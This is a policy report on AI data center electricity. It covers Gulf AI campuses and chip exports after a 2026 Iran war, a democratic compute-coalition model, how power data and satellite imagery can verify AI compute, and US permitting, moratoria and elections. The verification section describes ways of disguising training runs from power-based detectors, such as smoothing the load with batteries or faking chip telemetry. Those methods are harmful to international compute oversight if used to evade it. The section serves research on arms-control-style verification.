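In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the UAE, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1 GW data center (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the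 United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE would have to build most of that supply, and any new gas plants would need turbines from the same few manufacturers that American developers are waiting on. But it can offer a government that can choose a site, find the money and approve a power plant without years of hearings.

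Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. With cooling and other equipment, 35,000 of these chips need about 110 MW, so filling 6 GW would take nearly two million. The size of Saudi Arabia's AI industry therefore depends at least as much on later decisions in Washington as on Saudi power plants.

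By late 2026 the two countries had built far less than they had announced. Construction began in 2025 on the first 1 GW in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE for OpenAI, Oracle and others. The first 200 MW was due in 2026, and reports in mid-November still described it as expected.

### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a purported map of its location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and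 also came under attack.

The UAE has since been redesigning the project. It will probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of one 26-square-kilometer campus, four people told Reuters. The first phase is to go ahead at its current site, with added protection. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

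Spreading the project across several sites makes it harder to destroy but loses part of its original appeal. Each site needs its own grid connection, the sites need long-distance fiber, and underground buildings need a way to get rid of their heat. Reuters could not establish how much cost or delay the changes would add.

Investors have not withdrawn. OpenAI signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Humain also said it was on schedule.

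### The argument over Gulf exports

The case for sending chips to the Gulf is strongest if American companies cannot get power at home. Chips that would otherwise sit in a Texas warehouse can run American models in Abu Dhabi, with American firms helping to operate the site. Gulf money also helps pay for data centers in the United States. The exports give a wealthy region a reason to buy American technology and limit its dealings with Huawei. Chips become outdated within several years, so a government that breaks its promises risks losing the next shipment.

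Critics answer that the host holds the chips in the meantime. Once hundreds of thousands of them are in Abu Dhabi, the UAE has some control over who uses them. Washington can refuse to send more, but it can't easily get back the ones already there.

Smuggling is another worry. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Malaysian case may overstate the danger in the Gulf, because a large campus with American partners should be easier to inspect than a chain of resellers. Remote use is harder to detect than smuggling, because a Chinese customer could rent the chips through another company without anyone moving them.

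Phillips-Robins and colleagues object on political grounds that the countries hosting AI data centers will influence who controls the technology and what values it has. They think authoritarian governments would use it for repression and be more likely to hide accidents. But hosting a data center doesn't by itself let a government rewrite the model that runs there, and a model that OpenAI trains in Texas would have much the same values when run in Abu Dhabi. The objection is stronger when a firm like G42, which the state's security adviser controls, owns the chips and decides who uses them.

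The war weakened the case for the exports, since part of the Gulf's appeal was its reputation as a safe place to invest. A dispersed project with bunkers and air defenses may still be worth building, but it is no longer clearly a quick way to avoid the limits of the American grid. The displacement argument had also changed by then, because American companies were short of chips for most of 2026, so a shipment to Abu Dhabi was more likely to leave a data center elsewhere with power but no chips.

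### Carnegie's compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies build the additional capacity among themselves. They base the proposal on a financial model of a 100 MW data center in each of ten countries. The model includes construction, hardware, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time needed to get a project running in each country.

In their model, a year's delay costs an American site $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, and doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. They estimate that a six-month delay costs $353 million, almost exactly a tenth of the earlier estimate for a site ten times as large, although the two methods count different losses. Their results depend on disputable assumptions about future revenue, so they trust the ranking more than the dollar figures.

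| Country or scenario | Months from approval to first operation | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, without the war | 22 | First of ten, 3.5% more valuable than a US site |
| United States | 24 | Second |
| United States, one year slower | 36 | Fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Behind the leaders |
| South Korea | 40 | Behind the leaders |
| Germany | 42 | Last |
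| UAE, short war | 28 | 1.7% less valuable than a US site |
| UAE, long war | 34 | Sixth, 7.8% less valuable than a US site |

The war scenarios also include higher construction and insurance costs. By one estimate, the price of insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage.

The proposal has two parts. At home, each democracy would speed up permits and grid connections, make it easier for data centers to accept curtailment, and support clean on-site generation until the grid is ready. Governments could offer developers a fast track in return for clean energy, grid investment or tax commitments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against subsidies because the industry has plenty of money and mostly lacks time.

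Members would fast-track each other's investments and cooperate on critical minerals and other parts of the supply chain they don't control. They would also share research on AI safety and security, and agree on common rules for transparency and incident reporting. The stated aim is to have more of the world's AI computing in democracies without speeding up its overall growth. That makes sense when chips are scarce, because a new data center in Finland mostly takes chips that would have gone somewhere else.

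The model gives the coalition a good economic argument. Even before the war, the UAE's advantage over the United States was only 3.5 percent of a site's value, less than the 8.5 percent that a 5 percent rise in revenue would add. Companies could avoid the Gulf at little cost if a democratic country could build about as fast. Finland, Canada and India already come close. If India finished projects a year sooner, it would rank second.

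Supplying a 100 MW site is a small test, however, because Abu Dhabi offered 5 GW with the backing of a single government. Few democracies could supply even 1 GW at one location by 2030. Germany and South Korea are among the richest potential members of a coalition, but also among the slowest to supply power. They would have to cut more than a year from their timelines before the coalition could offer American companies power without a long wait, and their voters may object to the power lines.

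The proposal also does not remove the need for export controls. A coalition that hosted more chips would still have to decide who could buy or rent them. If its members solved their power problem, they could use nearly every chip that Nvidia could make, and each H200 sent to China would again reduce their own supply.

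## What electricity use reveals about AI development

Export controls work only if governments can find out where large numbers of chips are and who is using them. Even smuggled chips need electricity, and 100,000 H100s need about 200 MW. Supplying that much power involves applications, permits, substations and meter readings, and outsiders can track much of this.

### Before construction

The first electricity record of a planned data center is the request for a grid connection, often made years before the site opens. But a request is weak evidence of what a company will build, because many requests in the queues are speculative or duplicates.

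Permits are more reliable, because a company usually files them for a building it has already designed. Epoch AI learns a lot from air-quality permits, which data centers need for their diesel backup generators. These permits list the number and size of the generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though owners of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup. An application for gas turbines may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But companies change their plans after filing, and what governments publish varies widely, especially outside the United States.

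### Counting fans from above

Once construction starts, satellites can photograph it. Analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its substation, its rows of backup generators and its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the best guide to size, because it has to remove nearly all the energy that the chips use. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The estimate for a site is then:

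**IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to 212 MW of heat removal.

Few estimates come that close. The model's prediction for a cooling unit can be off by a factor of two in either direction, because owners can run similar-looking units differently. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with other figures, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of those figures, but Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's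 Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Epoch looks for several kinds of evidence at each site. For Abilene, it had six estimates of power per building, based on evidence such as company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

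Satellite and aerial images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW project in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the frame was still unfinished in August. Aerial photographs also revealed the 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, which is within the limit of the new permit.

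It is harder to see whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, relies on parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite pictures. Epoch concluded from these signs that the site's IT power grew from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a heat-sensing satellite that may make such judgments easier.

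### From megawatts to operations

Suppose an inspector knows that a site drew 100 MW for 90 days and that it runs H100s. Each chip, with its share of the server, takes 1.28 kilowatts. The network and cooling multipliers used earlier, 1.14 and 1.4, raise that to 2.03 kilowatts, so the site can run about 49,000 chips. An H100 can perform 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, developers get only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the useful share at about 50 percent for a typical training run. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so:

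**49,000 chips × 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 0.5 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations**

That is almost twice the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The table repeats the calculation with Nvidia's B300 and with the mix of Ascend chips that Epoch believes Huawei runs at Horinger.

| Chip | Power per chip, with everything that supports it | Chips on 100 MW | Operations in 90 days |
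|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 kW | 49,000 | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| B300 | 3.2 kW | 31,000 | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Huawei Ascend, in H100-equivalents | 2.9 kW | 34,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The same meter reading can correspond to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 2.3, depending on the chips, so an inspector who doesn't know which chips a site uses has to guess. Epoch bases its guess on which chips the owner was buying a few months before the site opened.

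The other assumptions matter as much. Epoch thinks most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work ranges from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task. Across that range, 100 MW of H100s could perform anything from 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A developer in a hurry will be far above the bottom of that range, but the range is wide enough that power is better evidence of what a site could not have done than of what it did. Even at full theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, a 5 MW site with H100s could not reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

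### Why a power threshold has to keep falling

A fixed threshold in megawatts exempts sites with more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. A legislator might still prefer one, because megawatts are easier to check than operations. Suppose a law applies to every AI site above 100 MW. At Epoch AI's rate of 40 percent a year, chips would be 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or 5.4, times as efficient after five years, and the computing that once took 100 MW would take 19 MW. A company could then build a 99 MW site with more than five times the computing power that the legislator had in mind, and the law would not apply to it.

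Lowering the threshold every year fixes that, but it also brings in sites with older chips. A 19 MW threshold would cover a site with five-year-old chips that does less than a fifth of the computing of a site with new chips using the same power. The threshold would also drop below 10 MW in just under seven years, and AI sites that small are hard to tell from other buildings. Better algorithms would make this happen sooner, since they reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

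A power threshold also doesn't limit how long training lasts, so a company could stay under it by training at lower power for longer. It would make more sense to set the legal limit in total computing operations and use power only to decide which sites to inspect.

### Training or serving?

Electricity use doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site it has measured, or how much of it they use, because the rental contracts are secret. A smuggled B300 also draws the same power as a legal one. Meter readings don't show which model the chips are running or what that model can do.

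Electricity use is more likely to reveal whether a data center is training a model or serving users, because the two use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a load that stays near its maximum for days or months, while inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which training peaked within about 3 percent of the equipment's rated power and inference peaked about 21 percent below it. These are only tendencies, since a company could make inference look just as steady by running batch work at night, when demand is low.

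Measuring power more often can reveal training runs. In a typical large run, all the chips compute for a fraction of a second, then pause together to exchange results, so the whole building's power use drops about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. This required at least two power readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so an ordinary billing meter would be too slow.

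The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a training run, and most failed. Mixing in other work didn't help, even when training was only a fifth of the load. The best disguise varied how much work the chips did between exchanges, which hid 73 percent of five-minute windows. The detector still caught 87 percent of these runs over a full day, and in a small test the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

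These results come from simulated data centers, because companies don't publish measurements this detailed. The inference model is the weaker part of the simulation because Kimpson and colleagues had to invent it, and the false-alarm rate depends on that model. Large batches of inference can also use power in a regular rhythm, as training does. If an agreement allows small training runs, the detector will find those too, but it won't show their size.

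A battery could defeat this method by discharging while the chips compute and recharging while they pause, which would make the site's load look flat from outside. Operators already have an innocent reason to install one, because it protects the grid from swings in demand. An inspector would then need access to the site to measure the swings, with a meter either between the battery and the chips or on the battery itself, whose charging would follow the same rhythm.

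Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference. The software detected this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model updates raised detection to at least 98 percent.

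*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's own sensors instead, with similar accuracy. This is much cheaper than putting a probe on every cable, but the owner's software reports the readings and could fake them.

### What verification proposals ask of power meters

Researchers who design international AI agreements want power data to find hidden data centers and check declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which would monitor electricity use to find hidden sites. Inspectors would search utility records for large loads that barely change between day and night.

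At 10 MW, that search also finds smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and somewhere between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centers worldwide. At 1 MW it also finds hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts there are millions of candidates. Small sites are also hard to identify from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe image-recognition software that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, which is a little pessimistic about how small a cluster the software can find, because cooling and other equipment bring the power draw of that many chips closer to 20 MW.

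Whether this is good enough depends on the limit an agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. By the earlier calculation, 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days would take about 530 MW of H100s or 330 MW of B300s, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> would take half a megawatt, about as much as a large hotel uses. The proposal with that limit would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s need only 33 kilowatts.

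Searching utility records also requires the utility's help, which a government breaking the agreement would not allow. A site with its own power plant wouldn't appear in the records, although its turbines might show up in satellite images, as turbines did in Memphis. Koopmanschap and Barten see power data mainly as a complement to images, for example when a building looks ordinary but draws 20 MW.

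Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors at declared sites use power meters to count the hours that chips were active, then ask the owner to account for them. Suppose the site with 49,000 H100s was active for all 90 days, or 106 million chip-hours, and its owner declares one training run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the inspectors assume that the run used 50 percent of the chips' capacity, it accounts for 84 million of those hours. The other 22 million would be enough for a secret run of about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But if the owner's engineers achieved only 40 percent, the declared run took nearly all the hours, and the inspectors would wrongly suspect an honest company. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such companies improve their efficiency, or compare the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce.

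To trust the meters, inspectors would also need to seal them, watch them with cameras, and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but they also count the power used by cooling and other equipment, which makes the estimate less precise. Measuring each chip could mean adding thousands of devices inside the servers. Baker and colleagues say that much of this technology still has to be built and tested. They treat power metering as one of several checks, along with whistleblowers and monitoring of the data that passes between chips.

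### What the European Union already collects

The European Union collects far simpler data. According to Brookings, its energy efficiency directive makes large data centers report their total energy use, water use and renewable energy so that officials can assess their efficiency. Brookings suggests that the figures could also help show how AI is adding to electricity demand, but they can't show much about any one site's AI work. A data center that reports 700 gigawatt-hours for a year drew 80 MW on average, but it may have run steadily at that level or drawn 160 MW for six months and almost nothing for the rest. The total also doesn't separate AI from other computing.

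The EU's AI Act comes closer to what an inspector would want. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and legal analysts read this as including each model's known or estimated energy use. A voluntary code asks for the energy used in training. If a developer reported 216 gigawatt-hours, which is 100 MW for 90 days, and named the chips, officials could repeat the calculation above. But the figure would come from the developer, so to check it, officials would need to know which data centers were used to train the model and compare it with their meter readings, allowing for everything else those sites were running.

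## Who can refuse, delay or cut off a data center's power

Knowing that a building draws 100 MW is useful to a government only if some official can act on it. In the United States, many officials can, but none controls a data center's electricity alone, and lawmakers gave them their powers for other purposes, such as keeping prices fair or the air clean.

| Who | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
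| City, county or township | Refuse to rezone land or issue a building permit; limit noise | Land use |
| State utility commission | Reject or change rates, special contracts and plans for power plants | Fair prices, reliable service |
| Utility | Set connection dates and contract terms; disconnect customers who break them | Running and paying for its network |
| State or local air agency | Refuse permits for turbines and backup generators | Public health |
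| Grid operator | Require upgrades before a site connects; order cuts in a shortage | Preventing blackouts |
| FERC | Reject the terms of interstate transmission service | Fair access and wholesale prices |
| US Energy Secretary | Order power plants to run in an emergency | Preventing blackouts |
| Governor | Tell state agencies to pause approvals | Varies by state |

The utility has the least freedom to refuse. Most states give it a monopoly in its area and in return require it to serve customers there on reasonable terms. But it can quote a connection date years away, which for a developer in a hurry has much the same effect as a refusal.

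Utility commissions have more freedom but don't always use it. Large customers often negotiate special contracts that depart from the utility's published rates, and in many states the commission must approve them. A Harvard review of such cases in 40 states, cited in the law firm Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), found that commissions often approved the contracts without much analysis. Kansas lets its commission approve a contract that doesn't cover the costs the customer causes, if the contract is in the state's interest. As of 2024, Mississippi did not require approval for data center contracts.

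Fewer bodies can cut power to a data center that is already running. A utility can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay or endangers the network, and a grid operator can order cuts when supply runs short. The Energy Secretary has mostly used emergency powers to add supply. During a winter storm in January 2026, for example, the Secretary authorized grid operators to have data centers run their backup generators.

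### One project in Michigan

In 2025 the developer Related Digital proposed a 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI and Oracle on farmland in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. The project required rezoning, which the township board refused in September. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was violating a Michigan law that forbids local governments to ban a land use completely if there is a demonstrated need for it. The township, which has a little over 2,000 residents, settled within weeks, allowing the project in return for noise limits and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local causes.

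The local utility, DTE, then negotiated a 19-year contract that requires the customer to pay for at least 80 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. A second contract covers batteries. The Michigan Public Service Commission could have rejected both contracts, or held a full hearing in which opponents could question witnesses. In December 2025 it approved them with conditions and without that hearing, over the objections of the state's attorney general.

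Other bodies could still hold up a project at this stage. The grid operator and the owner of the transmission lines can require upgrades before the site gets full power. State environmental officials can withhold permits for backup generators or for building on wetlands.

The township used its right to refuse, but the refusal lasted only until the developer sued. Zoning is a stronger veto where state law gives towns more freedom or where they can afford a long lawsuit.

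Residents can also sue. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centers next to a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not given the public proper notice. AInauten's *Stymied datacentre projects threaten global AI revolution* reports that the project has also lost a key backer.

### Senate Bill 6 in Texas

Texas passed the best-known state law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies to customers of 75 MW or more, and regulators may lower that threshold. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study, show that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in the state. If it wants to take power directly from an existing power plant, the Public Utility Commission has 180 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions.

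Senate Bill 6 also covers shortages like the one in February 2021, when a winter storm forced ERCOT to cut about 20 GW of demand and millions of homes lost power. Utilities usually respond to a shortage by rotating outages among neighborhood lines, but the largest customers can escape these outages because they connect directly to the high-voltage network. The law requires large loads that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in such an emergency. If a large customer has backup generators that cover at least half of its demand, ERCOT can also tell it to run them or use less power.

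Ten campuses of 300 MW could together give up 3 GW, as much as 2.5 million American homes use on average. The duty places little burden on a developer because such emergencies may last a few hours or days and come years apart, whereas the flexible connection in the earlier example required 44 hours of curtailment every year. The law's main gap is that it exempts sites connected before 2026 from the curtailment requirement.

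### Minimum payments in Virginia, new supply in Ireland

Virginia relies on prices. In November 2025 its utility commission approved a new rate class for customers of Dominion, the state's main utility, that use 25 MW or more at a fairly steady rate. From January 2027 these customers must sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation. A developer that reserves 300 MW but uses only 100 MW will still pay for 255 MW of transmission and distribution capacity and 180 MW of generation. The minimum for generation is presumably lower because Dominion can sell spare electricity but can't easily move a substation.

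Latham & Watkins found that when states require data centers to pay for a minimum share of the power they reserve, that share is commonly about 80 percent. These minimums protect other customers if a data center never uses all the power it reserved, and they discourage developers from reserving power they may not need. They do little to slow a company that is sure of its demand, because it expects to use nearly everything it reserves.

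Ireland requires more of data centers. Under the policy that ended the freeze around Dublin, a data center must have the matching generation or storage on site or nearby and offer it to the electricity market. Within about six years, it must also get 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. A 100 MW site that draws 80 MW on average would need about 560 gigawatt-hours a year from those projects, or the output of more than 200 MW of onshore wind turbines. A large AI company could afford this, but it would need a site and planning permission for the wind farm as well as for the data center.

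### The White House pledge

In January 2026, President Trump wrote that Americans should never pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. A senior official said the White House was working with the largest companies to ensure that they "have their own generation," according to Latham & Watkins. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades whether or not they use the electricity.

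The pledge is voluntary and has no penalties. The companies also can't keep it on their own, because state commissions decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. A promise to pay also won't get anyone a gas turbine before 2031. In February, federal agencies were reportedly holding up approval of at least 73 GW of solar projects. Even if only 13 percent of that capacity counted toward meeting peak demand, the low share PJM credits to solar, the projects would add 9.5 GW.

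According to Arshad, some states have gone beyond a pledge and now require data centers to bring their own power, starting with Delaware in August 2026.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new approvals. Towns and counties imposed most of those in force. New York adopted the first statewide one on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on new data centers that need more than 50 MW. It lasts up to a year, while officials study how data centers affect the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, reports that projects with more than 12 GW of demand were then seeking grid connections in the state, and that legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but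 the governor vetoed it.

Texas followed on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals until regulators could audit the data centers waiting to connect. That queue had grown to more than 1,800 projects and 474 GW (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers had to disclose who owned the project, what tax breaks it would get, how much water and power it would use, and what they were doing to protect neighbors. Abbott told regulators to deny a grid connection to any project that failed. He said he acted because some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

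Gov. Abbott's order to "pause" data center approvals in Texas was narrower than it sounded. Eleven days later, officials said the audit covered only the 250 to 300 projects in the first batch that ERCOT planned to study together (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These projects still added up to 200 GW, more than twice the grid's record peak. But ERCOT had already planned to check them, so the order mainly moved the checks ahead of the grid studies and added some requirements. Many other projects were not covered (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

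ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). State environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18 (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). A few months' delay probably did little harm to most of the audited projects, because they were still waiting for their grid studies and would not have needed chips for a long time.

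A pause in Loudoun County, Virginia, may be better evidence of how opinion has changed. The county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. They pay almost half of its property taxes, which has cut the tax rate for homeowners by nearly 40 percent, according to Latham & Watkins. DCD reports that the county board still voted in September to pause new applications.

Developers who sue over a moratorium face an unfavorable precedent. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers might do better to argue that an official had no authority to order the pause, or that a supposedly temporary ban has become permanent.

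In August 2026 KRDO, a Colorado television station, cited Goldman Sachs's view that getting construction permits was a bigger hurdle for data centers than moratoria.

### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen. Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Ohio, ten cities and villages amended their charters to restrict large data centers, several with more than 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026).

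These were places where opponents had already organized, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how unpopular data centers are nationally. A better measure is a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Arshad, in which 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area. A local ban applies only within the town, and a developer can often find another town. The ban matters more if the town has something rare, such as a substation with spare capacity.

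Races for state office may have more effect, because the winners control statewide decisions. The table combines positions that Ruddock reports with what each office can do about them.

| Winner | Position | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Hinojosa, governor of Texas | Called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions | Appoint utility commissioners and sign or veto bills |
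| Keisha Lance Bottoms, governor of Georgia | Pause construction statewide | Direct state agencies, but not the elected utility commission |
| Hannah Pingree, governor of Maine | Pause construction statewide | Sign a moratorium like the one that failed in 2026 |
| Democrats, three of five seats on Georgia's utility commission | Campaigned on data centers' effect on bills | Decide rates and approve power plants |
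| James Talarico, US senator for Texas | End the state's sales tax exemption for data centers | Nothing directly, since it is a state tax |
| Abdul El-Sayed, US senator for Michigan | Supports a local moratorium and federal regulation | Vote on federal law |

The Texas legislature meets in January 2027, around the time Hinojosa takes office, so the pause Hinojosa asked for might last only a few months. The change in Georgia could last longer. Democrats had not controlled the state's commission since 1996. The commission can refuse to let the state's main utility build plants for data centers or charge households for those plants. But in December 2025, before the first two new Democrats took their seats, it approved almost 10 GW of new supply, mostly for data centers, so the new majority will have more say over who pays for those plants than over whether the utility builds them.

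### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth about $96 billion, that developers lost or had to postpone amid local opposition in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). That was more than in the previous two years combined, Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* notes. Sightline Climate, a data firm, tracks data centers larger than 50 MW, whatever the reason for their delay. By early 2026 it had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Its list had 777 projects, apparently the same ones that Currence follows.

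| Who counted | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | Blocked or delayed amid local opposition |
| Sightline Climate | Projects announced since January 2024, as of early 2026 | 9 of 777 | Canceled for any reason |
| Goldman Sachs | January to October 2026 | 86, of which 76 linked to local opposition | Canceled or significantly delayed |

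Goldman's 86 probably leaves out many ordinary delays over power and equipment, so local opposition may not cause nearly nine in ten failures, as the figure suggests. Mills doesn't report how the bank counted, and the result depends heavily on the method. A list compiled from public reports would contain too many fights with neighbors, because a lost zoning vote makes the local news and a transformer that arrives a year late usually doesn't.

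None of the counts measures how much computing was lost. If a town rejects a duplicate project that the developer would have dropped anyway, the count rises but the amount of AI computing stays the same.

### Bills, water, noise and AI itself

Opponents mostly raise local concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Water is a bigger issue in dry places, and noise matters most to people who live near the fans or turbines. An organizer whom Ruddock interviewed said some voters in rural Texas also resented tax breaks for data centers while the state was closing schools.

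Some evidence supports the worry about bills. A Cornell University study that Arshad cites estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17 percent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so a 20 percent rise would add 6 to 10 percent to the bill if the utility passed all of it on. Across the four grids in the study, data centers paid $3.12 billion (38 percent) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth, and everyone else paid the other $5.1 billion.

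Some of the concern is about AI itself, but mainly about its economic impact, which Betz mentions as one of the issues voters raised. Fear of dangerous AI systems may also have moved some voters, but the rules barely reflect it. New York's moratorium starts at 50 MW regardless of what the chips are used for, and the Texas audit covers water and ownership, not models. None of the rules described here restricts which models a company can train.

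### What the industry answers

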